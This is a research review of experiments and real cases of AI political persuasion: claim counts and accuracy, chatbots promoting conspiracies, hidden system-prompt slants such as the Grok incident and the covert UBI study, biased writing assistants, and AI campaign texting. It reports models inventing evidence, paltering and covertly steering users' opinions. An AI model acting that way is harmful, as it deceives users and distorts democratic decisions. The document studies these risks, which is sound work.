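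The researchers also restricted the AI to human speed and length, so that its messages averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds. The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. However, its conversations lasted 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so it may have needed more messages to achieve the same result. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points.

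Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and predicted it better than the number of words did. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a clear difference between humans and AIs. The earlier experiment with 707 issues found a similar but weaker relationship, with the number of claims explaining 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

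This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but it doesn't show why. Each claim may add a little persuasion. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Only the last of these would clearly bypass the listener's judgement, so the explanation affects whether this counts as persuasion in the narrow sense or as manipulation.

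Speech limits how much anyone can say, so phone calls should remove much of the AI's advantage in speed. In the experiment that *The Sound of Persuasion* describes, AI agents phoned 4,300 people in the United States. The calls lasted two to three minutes and used GPT-4o, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). The AI asked for the person's view of defence spending or aid to the poor, then argued for the opposite side. On average, opinions moved towards the AI's position, more so on defence than on aid, so a chatbot evidently does not need 300 words per reply to have some effect. The researchers, who published the results in *PNAS*, mainly wanted to know whether a male voice persuades better than a female one. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that the voice's gender made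 no meaningful difference.

### True and false claims

A persuader who benefits from making more claims has little incentive to check them. In the experiment with 707 issues, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer release of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also more persuasive than the older release, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

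Hackenburg's team estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In an average condition, the models made about six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors may arise because a model that has to produce two dozen facts in a few minutes runs out of well-established ones. Listeners were poor at detecting errors. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

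Vargiu and Nai report that, across the countries and models in Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. All the chatbots had been instructed to be truthful.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, directly tested whether a chatbot persuades people more easily of the truth than of falsehoods. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and 91% of these theories were rated false in fact-checking. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference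 between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced much the same result, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

The truth did have an advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Yet participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it than after talking to the one that argued against them.

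When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the increase in belief it could produce fell to 4.6 points, while the decrease stayed at about 11 points. In some conversations the model began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, it could still mislead by selecting true but suggestive details and leaving out the context. Checking each claim separately would not catch this technique, which is known as paltering.

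A fourth experiment compared four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a powerful model that mostly refuses such instructions, though the other three models followed them readily.

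People were more cautious about what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rate how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model. This is a serious obstacle to spreading a false belief from person to person, because people whom the chatbot convinces may keep the belief to themselves. However, participants never published the posts, and they might behave differently on a real account.

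The new beliefs could also be corrected. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. Outside an experiment, few people could expect a correction that comes straight after the deception and addresses each false claim.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

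A change of opinion affects an election or a law only if it leads people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate web page. After talking with a chatbot for about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. These figures are differences in the share of people who signed, unlike the shifts in average opinion above.

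The chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the best at getting people to sign the petition. The first study tested 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the second tested eight strategies. A version's effect on support for the petition did not predict its effect on signing in either study (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. A chatbot that could use all the strategies produced the largest, 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act also worked well.

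The correlations compare versions of the chatbot, so an individual's opinion may still be related to whether that person signs. A modest relationship would also be easy to miss with only eight strategies, all of which raised signing by fairly similar amounts. But the researchers found a plausible reason for the mismatch. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and behaviour mainly among those who did. Campaigners also distinguish between winning people over and getting supporters to turn out. An operator might influence an election by mobilising supporters without changing anyone's mind, and an experiment that measured only opinions would not detect this.

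The comparison with human experts also measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. However, signing a petition and giving away part of an unexpected pound are small commitments, so these results do not show that a chatbot could get people to change their vote or make a large regular donation.

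### How long the effects last

In the experiment with 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai give a similar figure, about a third, for Lin and colleagues' US voters. Chen and colleagues found a higher figure, just over half, after five weeks.

The contest with human experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked the participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments replied. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

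Together these figures suggest that opinions drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, yet roughly 14% of the effect of the AI conversations remained after a longer period. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments with different models. Still, even a small effect after so long is hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers.

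A campaign that wanted the full effect would have to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or repeat them. Hackenburg and his colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the change or add to it.

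## Can a chatbot's owner quietly change its users' politics?

People use a popular chatbot every day without having to be recruited, and the company behind it writes the system prompt for all of them. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made it repeatedly bring up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

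xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. As Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, the company said the change had bypassed its review process. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence of who wrote them. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor it around the clock.

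The Decoder (2025) noted that the company had blamed a similar incident in February on an unauthorized change. In July, after another change to its prompt, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. An owner can therefore change a chatbot's replies to everyone within hours, but may not get the replies it wanted.

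Users noticed the May change almost at once, whatever its purpose. A more careful owner would have the chatbot wait for a suitable moment to mention its view in passing.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this subtler approach in a 2026 field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. To get participants used to the service, they paid them for four weeks to do tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

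They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the system prompt now contained a hidden instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. The chatbot argued for UBI with people who opposed it and against UBI with people who supported it. Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot throughout. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but their final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI.

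Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. A second AI model checked each mention, and the software deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention looked forced. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

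Velez and his co-authors chose UBI because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. A chatbot can bring it up naturally when users ask about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Even so, the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the first group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story in every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This almost doubled the share, but 40% of the group still never saw UBI mentioned. Over the whole period, the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

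The two versions of the instruction were mirror images, but the pro-UBI version worked better. Arguments for UBI were easier to fit in than arguments against it, which often began by conceding the policy's benefits. Opponents of UBI moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it, while supporters moved 0.022 away from it.

### Why hints did so little

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure. Hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The margin of error around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true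 effect could be zero. The researchers also found no detectable effect in seven weekly surveys, and no sign that one was building up.

Part of the gap arises because many people never heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share who did by 51 percentage points. This is less than 60% partly because some mentions of UBI did not argue that side. If the instruction affected only people who heard the argument, they account for the whole average effect, so the effect on them is 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or roughly 0.07. Velez and colleagues, using unrounded figures, give 0.068.

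The argument's rarity explains a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap. If everyone who heard the argument had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

The hints were also short. In a typical conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Shorter hints may be less persuasive, since the experiments on assigned conversations suggest that making more claims persuades people more. Having more hints did not make up for this. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

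The comparison was also unequal because the survey measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the hints were weeks old. To allow for this, the researchers looked separately at people who had had a conversation in which UBI could come up shortly before the final survey.

| What the estimate covers | Average effect on the group | Effect on those who heard the argument |
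|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion, all respondents | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Opening in the last seven days | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Opening in the last 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| One open conversation, measured at once | 0.36 | – |

The pattern suggests a hint has some effect that soon fades. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and people who discuss jobs or money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else in other ways. Even the 24-hour figure is only about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation.

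The effect of the open conversation would have faded too. If 40% of it had remained after a month, roughly as with GPT-4o's conversations in the experiment with 707 issues, it would have fallen to about 0.14, still four times the effect of eight weeks of hints. The researchers planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hints had so little effect, so they could not measure how long either effect lasted.

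### What a more determined owner could do

The experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be for a real company. The researchers paid people to keep chatting, added features that prompted talk about the economy, and picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to move. They expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the experiment limited the chatbot's influence. It ran on commercial models with an added instruction, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade. It was deliberately discreet. The participants had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, and they had used the chatbot for only about four weeks. A company could also choose which sources its chatbot draws on, which this experiment did not test.

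An owner who pushes harder risks putting users off, because they noticed even the discreet version. People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated the service as more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more intent on persuading them (by 0.13) than people with the ordinary chatbot did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 each). These effects were larger than the instruction's effect on people's opinion of UBI.

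These differences are still small, about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Neither trust in the service nor the number of messages people sent fell detectably, though the weekly payment may have kept dissatisfied users from leaving. The open conversation persuaded people even though they noticed its bias, rating it 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a neutral chat.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade fairly openly to achieve much, and that users or outside auditors would then catch it. But a pilot test on their own platform suggests that an owner could get around this by letting users choose the subject and slanting the answers whenever the right subject came up.

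In the pilot, the researchers offered the 4,423 people then enrolled payment to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and to steer web searches towards sources that supported this. For the other half, it was instructed to give a balanced account. The slanted chatbot made opinions of social media more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks after that. By nine weeks it had shrunk to 0.03, which could be due to chance.

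The effect on one belief lasted longer. Eight weeks after the first measurement, people who had used the slanted chatbot were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations. This belief is about what other people believe, so it is itself part of social reality.

The instructions were secret in both cases, but the pilot's effect was about two and a half times as large as the effect of the UBI hints on the people who heard them. Secrecy alone evidently does not make persuasion weak. The UBI chatbot had the harder task of fitting its case into conversations about other topics.

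### Opinions built into a writing assistant

A writing assistant can suggest a view each time its user pauses, and the user may write that view down. The assistant doesn't need to bring up the subject because the user has already chosen it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3, an early large language model. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they stopped typing, and a hidden prompt made its suggestions favour one side. When people argued the opposite side, its suggestions still tended to agree with them, so the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

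People who wrote with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in any given sentence as people who wrote unaided. The assisted writers wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole. The slant also affected those who spent four to six minutes on the task, so people were not just accepting text to finish quickly.

The participants' own opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the opposite direction. Because the comparison group had no assistant, part of each difference could come from having help of any kind, but only the assistants' slant can explain why opinions moved in opposite directions.

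Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with their assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect, because the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of shifting towards it as arguments accumulated. They suggest that people partly infer their opinions from what they have just written.

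Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended the test to more political questions in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments involving 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Opinions moved towards the assistant's position by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, about as far as the open conversation moved opinions on UBI, though the questions differed. Warnings that the AI might be biased made little difference.

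The shift appeared even in people who did not accept the suggested text, so inferring their opinions from their own words cannot be the only cause. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation. Its participants made their own choices and accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they considered. The assistant influenced the result by leaving other ideas out.

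Biased writing also reaches people who never used the assistant. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and showed them to 11,091 readers. With AI help, the writers seemed more opinionated and more competent. Many writers objected to such distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning of them. Another 8,798 readers found the AI-assisted writing more persuasive when the AI distorted more. Nobody had told this AI to take a side. If an owner gave an assistant a slant, users would pass it on under their own names, and their readers would have no reason to suspect the company.

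This makes writing assistants look like a better tool for a secretive owner than a chatbot that drops hints. But in the experiments with slanted assistants, researchers chose the subject and measured opinions right after the task. People would use a real assistant mostly for emails and homework.

### How often people ask chatbots about politics

An owner who slants a chatbot's political answers can influence only people who ask it about politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data for April and May 2026 from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Politics and public records made up about 0.5% of US conversations, the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

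A broader definition gives a higher figure. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The numbers were similar in the UBI experiment, where about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms and only 0.04% concerned abortion.

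Unlike a campaign, a chatbot's owner already has its users' attention, but users seldom discuss politics with the chatbot. Such conversations become much more common near a vote. Free Systems found that primary elections in May raised the share of political conversations by about 20% in the states that held them. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. The effect of a slanted answer on that day would have almost no time to fade before the user voted.

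Who asks also matters. Velez and colleagues expect most of the people asking to be politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That is probably true for questions about a president or a governor. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures, where even an engaged voter may know nothing about the options.

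The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, plus those for lesser offices. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. Such a voter would struggle to notice if a chatbot left a suitable candidate off its list. The company would not have to raise the subject or argue with him, so the eight-week experiment does not test this case. The pilot on social media comes closer.

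### Small effects on many people

Even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election if a company produced it across millions of households. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* raises the concern that a biased AI writing assistant could change public attitudes, and then votes, if large numbers of people used it. The size of the effect depends on how many voters one company reaches, and in what kind of conversation.

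Suppose 1,000,000 voters are evenly split on a ballot measure, and 250,000 of them, also evenly split, use the same chatbot. If the owner has the chatbot drop hints in favour of the measure and 1% of the 125,000 opponents who use it switch sides, the measure gains 1,250 votes and the margin changes by 2,500, or a quarter of a percentage point. The margin would change by 9,250 votes at the top of the experiment's margin of error, 3.7%, while the owner would gain nothing at the bottom.

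Most companies' chatbots reach fewer than a quarter of all voters. Epoch AI estimated that between 3% and 4.4% of US adults used Claude in a given week in the spring of 2026. If 4% of voters used the chatbot, the hints would change the margin by 400 votes.

Now suppose that instead of dropping hints, the owner slants the chatbot's answers only for people who ask about the election. A Pew Research Center survey in October 2026 found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). If half of them use this chatbot, that is 40,000 voters, of whom 20,000 oppose the measure. If a slanted answer worked as well as the open conversation about UBI, 21% of those opponents, or 4,200 people, would switch, and the margin would change by 8,400 votes. The owner would gain more than three times as much as from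 the hints while influencing less than a sixth as many users.

That second figure is probably too high. A short answer to a factual question is likely to persuade fewer people than a conversation designed to change their minds, and many users would check it against other sources or ask another company's chatbot. But the figure shows that biased answers to the few who ask are a greater danger than constant hints to everybody, particularly when they ask about contests they know little about.

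A slant also becomes harder to hide as more people receive it, because someone is more likely to compare answers with others. To affect a result, an owner would need the same slant in thousands of replies. An employee who knew of the instruction could also reveal it. In a local contest that only a few thousand people ask about, the owner would need fewer slanted replies, and fewer people would be able to recognise them.

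## Has AI persuasion moved real elections?

There is no good evidence so far that AI persuasion has changed the result of an election. Ordinary campaigning rarely changes many votes either, at least in the contests that get the most attention. The benchmark for AI's effect is therefore what campaigns achieved before it.

### What campaigns achieved before AI

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. The experiments tested mail, phone calls, doorstep canvassing and advertising during US campaigns. Their best estimate is that these methods have zero effect on which candidate people choose in general elections.

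The table gives the averages from the earlier studies, in percentage points.

| Type of election and contact | Average effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
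| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row works out to about one vote for every 800 voters contacted, or one for every 175 on the most optimistic reading of the same studies. The figure for primaries is very uncertain because it rests on seven estimates ranging from 0.4 to 42 points. The evidence on ballot measures is much firmer.

Inattention cannot explain the zero effect, because wherever the data allowed, Kalla and Broockman calculated the effect on people whom the campaign had reached. In their own studies, canvassers from a national organisation asked voters on their doorsteps which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. (The chatbots in the 2024 presidential experiment had similar instructions.) Nearly all of these studies found no effect on how people voted. The same organisation had persuaded voters in a 2015 primary and a special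 election, so the canvassers were not simply bad at their job.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that in a general election, a candidate's party label gives most voters the information they want, and most already agree with their party on the issues they care about. Learning more about the candidate therefore usually doesn't change their vote. By the autumn, they have also heard most of the arguments in the news and retained the ones they wanted to.

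A message can also work by bringing one consideration to mind, such as a candidate's record on crime. This is easier in spring, when there are few competing messages. Closer to the vote, people hear both sides, so no single consideration stands out and they drift back to their usual party. Two of the earlier studies tracked the effects of early contact over time, and in both the effects disappeared.

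Some campaigns have found exceptions. Working America, the canvassing organisation in these studies, ran large experiments early in the 2016 campaign to learn which groups of voters responded, then focused on those groups. In a summary written for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. The method needs a well-funded organisation and finds persuadable groups only in some elections.

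Research on advertising supports the same conclusion. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a new sample of Americans to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked about the candidates. The study comprised 59 experiments with 34,000 participants. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

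Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect of political ads hid large effects on particular groups. Much of the fear of AI targeting depends on such differences. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. These were survey experiments, so the effects on election day were probably even smaller.

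Field evidence on digital ads is consistent with this. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned online ads that were viewed more than 1.1 million times and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share, measured by precinct.

Small effects can still matter in a close race. Hewitt et al. (2024) cite research finding that television ads only slightly affect each person but, in large numbers, can meaningfully affect competitive elections. They also found that campaigns struggle to predict which ads will persuade, and that testing ads in experiments helps mainly those campaigns that can afford to run the most persuasive ones widely. AI makes it cheaper to produce many versions of an ad for testing, but campaigns still have to buy the airtime.

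### AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms

Before 2026, researchers had little AI persuasion in real elections to study. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that most observers saw no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the 2024 US general election, though they had only scattered examples as evidence. Campaigns and their supporters used AI mostly for open propaganda and satire.

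Two years later, campaigns were spending heavily on it. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of ads that AI had generated or enhanced. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported at least $19.7 million in spending on them as of late May. By early September, the group had counted at least 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that the total had reached $137 million by October.

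Campaigns' final spending on promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms was $187 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), citing the journalism organisation Poynter, reports that this was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. That implies campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024, so little that researchers may have missed some of the spending.

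The 2026 count is too low as well. The Wesleyan researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for obvious AI visuals and deepfakes (videos that show people doing or saying things they never did). But more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in the report that Rogelberg describes carried no disclaimer. This method would miss an unlabeled ad with convincing AI footage and no press coverage.

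Even so, AI ads were a small part of the campaign for most of the year. In late May, spending on all ads in congressional and gubernatorial races was close to $2 billion, about a hundred times the total for AI ads.

Republicans lost badly despite these ads, and their strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). The Democrat James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. He might have won by more without the deepfakes, but his victory shows that heavy use of them does not guarantee a candidate's defeat.

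There was never much reason to expect these ads to work better than older ones. The software changes how a campaign makes the pictures and voices, but the viewer still watches a short ad, probably among many others. The strong laboratory results for AI persuasion come from conversations rather than short ads.

### Chatbots that text voters

A few campaigns tried conversations by texting voters and letting a chatbot handle the replies. One supplier, Convos, builds a chatbot from a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to the Deseret News (2026). Voters who receive a text can reply at any time during the campaign.

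CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day, far more than staff and volunteers could manage. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging a Republican congressman in West Virginia. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centers that lacked local consent. He said using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

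In a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a group called Defend Our Courts worked with Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The messages supported the candidate Chris Taylor and invited questions about her record. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 0.9%, responded.

Another campaign did slightly better. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that 1.7% of the voters the campaign targeted responded to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people engaged for at least an hour for every 100,000 texted.

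The few people who talked to the chatbot for an hour gave it more attention than any participant in the ten-minute experiments. But they had chosen to talk, so many of them may have already supported the candidate. Neither campaign's figures include a comparison group, and a reply rate does not show whether the conversations changed votes.

Texting may also help by reminding supporters to vote, although Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* suggests that the gain is modest. The chatbots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this information to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Some people in the texting business expect a revolution, while others regard political texts as a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve.

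### What a persuaded voter costs

Running the chatbot costs very little, but with reply rates this low, the campaign also has to pay for many texts that nobody answers. Chen, Kalla and colleagues include this cost in their estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

A cost of this kind comes from a simple division:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per text ÷ (share who reply × share of repliers persuaded)

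Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 voters at 3 cents each, 1.7% reply, and the conversation changes the vote of 2% of those who reply. The reply rate is the real one above, while the price and the 2% are invented. The campaign spends $30,000, holds 17,000 conversations and changes 340 votes, at about $88 per vote. The table shows how these results change with the assumptions.

| Share who reply | Share of repliers persuaded | Voters persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
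|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2% | 340 | $88 |
| 3.4% | 2% | 680 | $44 |
| 1.7% | 1% | 170 | $176 |
| 1.7% | 0.125% (one in 800) | 21 | $1,412 |

The last row uses Kalla and Broockman's best guess for campaign contact shortly before a general election, which is that it persuades one voter in 800. If chatbots do no better, they are an expensive way to win votes. By the same guess, the figure of $100 per vote for traditional campaigning also looks low for the last weeks of a partisan race, because a doorstep conversation would have to cost 12.5 cents to match it.

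Scale, a problem that Chen and colleagues identified, may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In the invented election from the first section, the losing candidate trailed by 20,000 votes out of 1,000,000 and needed just over 10,000 people to switch. Persuading them at $88 each would cost about $880,000, which a serious campaign could raise. But the campaign has already texted the entire electorate and won over only 340 people. It could text everybody again, though each round would probably find fewer new people willing to talk.

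### Covert operations and Romania's annulled election

Governments that interfere in foreign elections might get more out of AI than domestic candidates do, because they do not have to label their messages or respect campaign law. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT, including some run from Russia, China and Iran. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

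Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, designed the Breakout Scale in 2020 to rate how far an influence operation spreads. A level 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. At level 2 it reaches either multiple platforms or multiple communities, and at level 3 it reaches both. It reaches level 4 when mainstream media pick it up and level 5 when celebrities repeat it. It reaches level 6 if it provokes a government response or other concrete action, or if it carries a call for violence.

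A low score is good evidence that an operation failed, since posts cannot persuade people who never see them, but a high score is much weaker evidence of success because the scale measures spread, not changes of opinion. OpenAI can report only the operations that used its models and that it caught. The operators in that first report also used much weaker models than today's.

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the most dramatic alleged case. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled well behind, came first in the opening round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and AI, in breach of electoral law.

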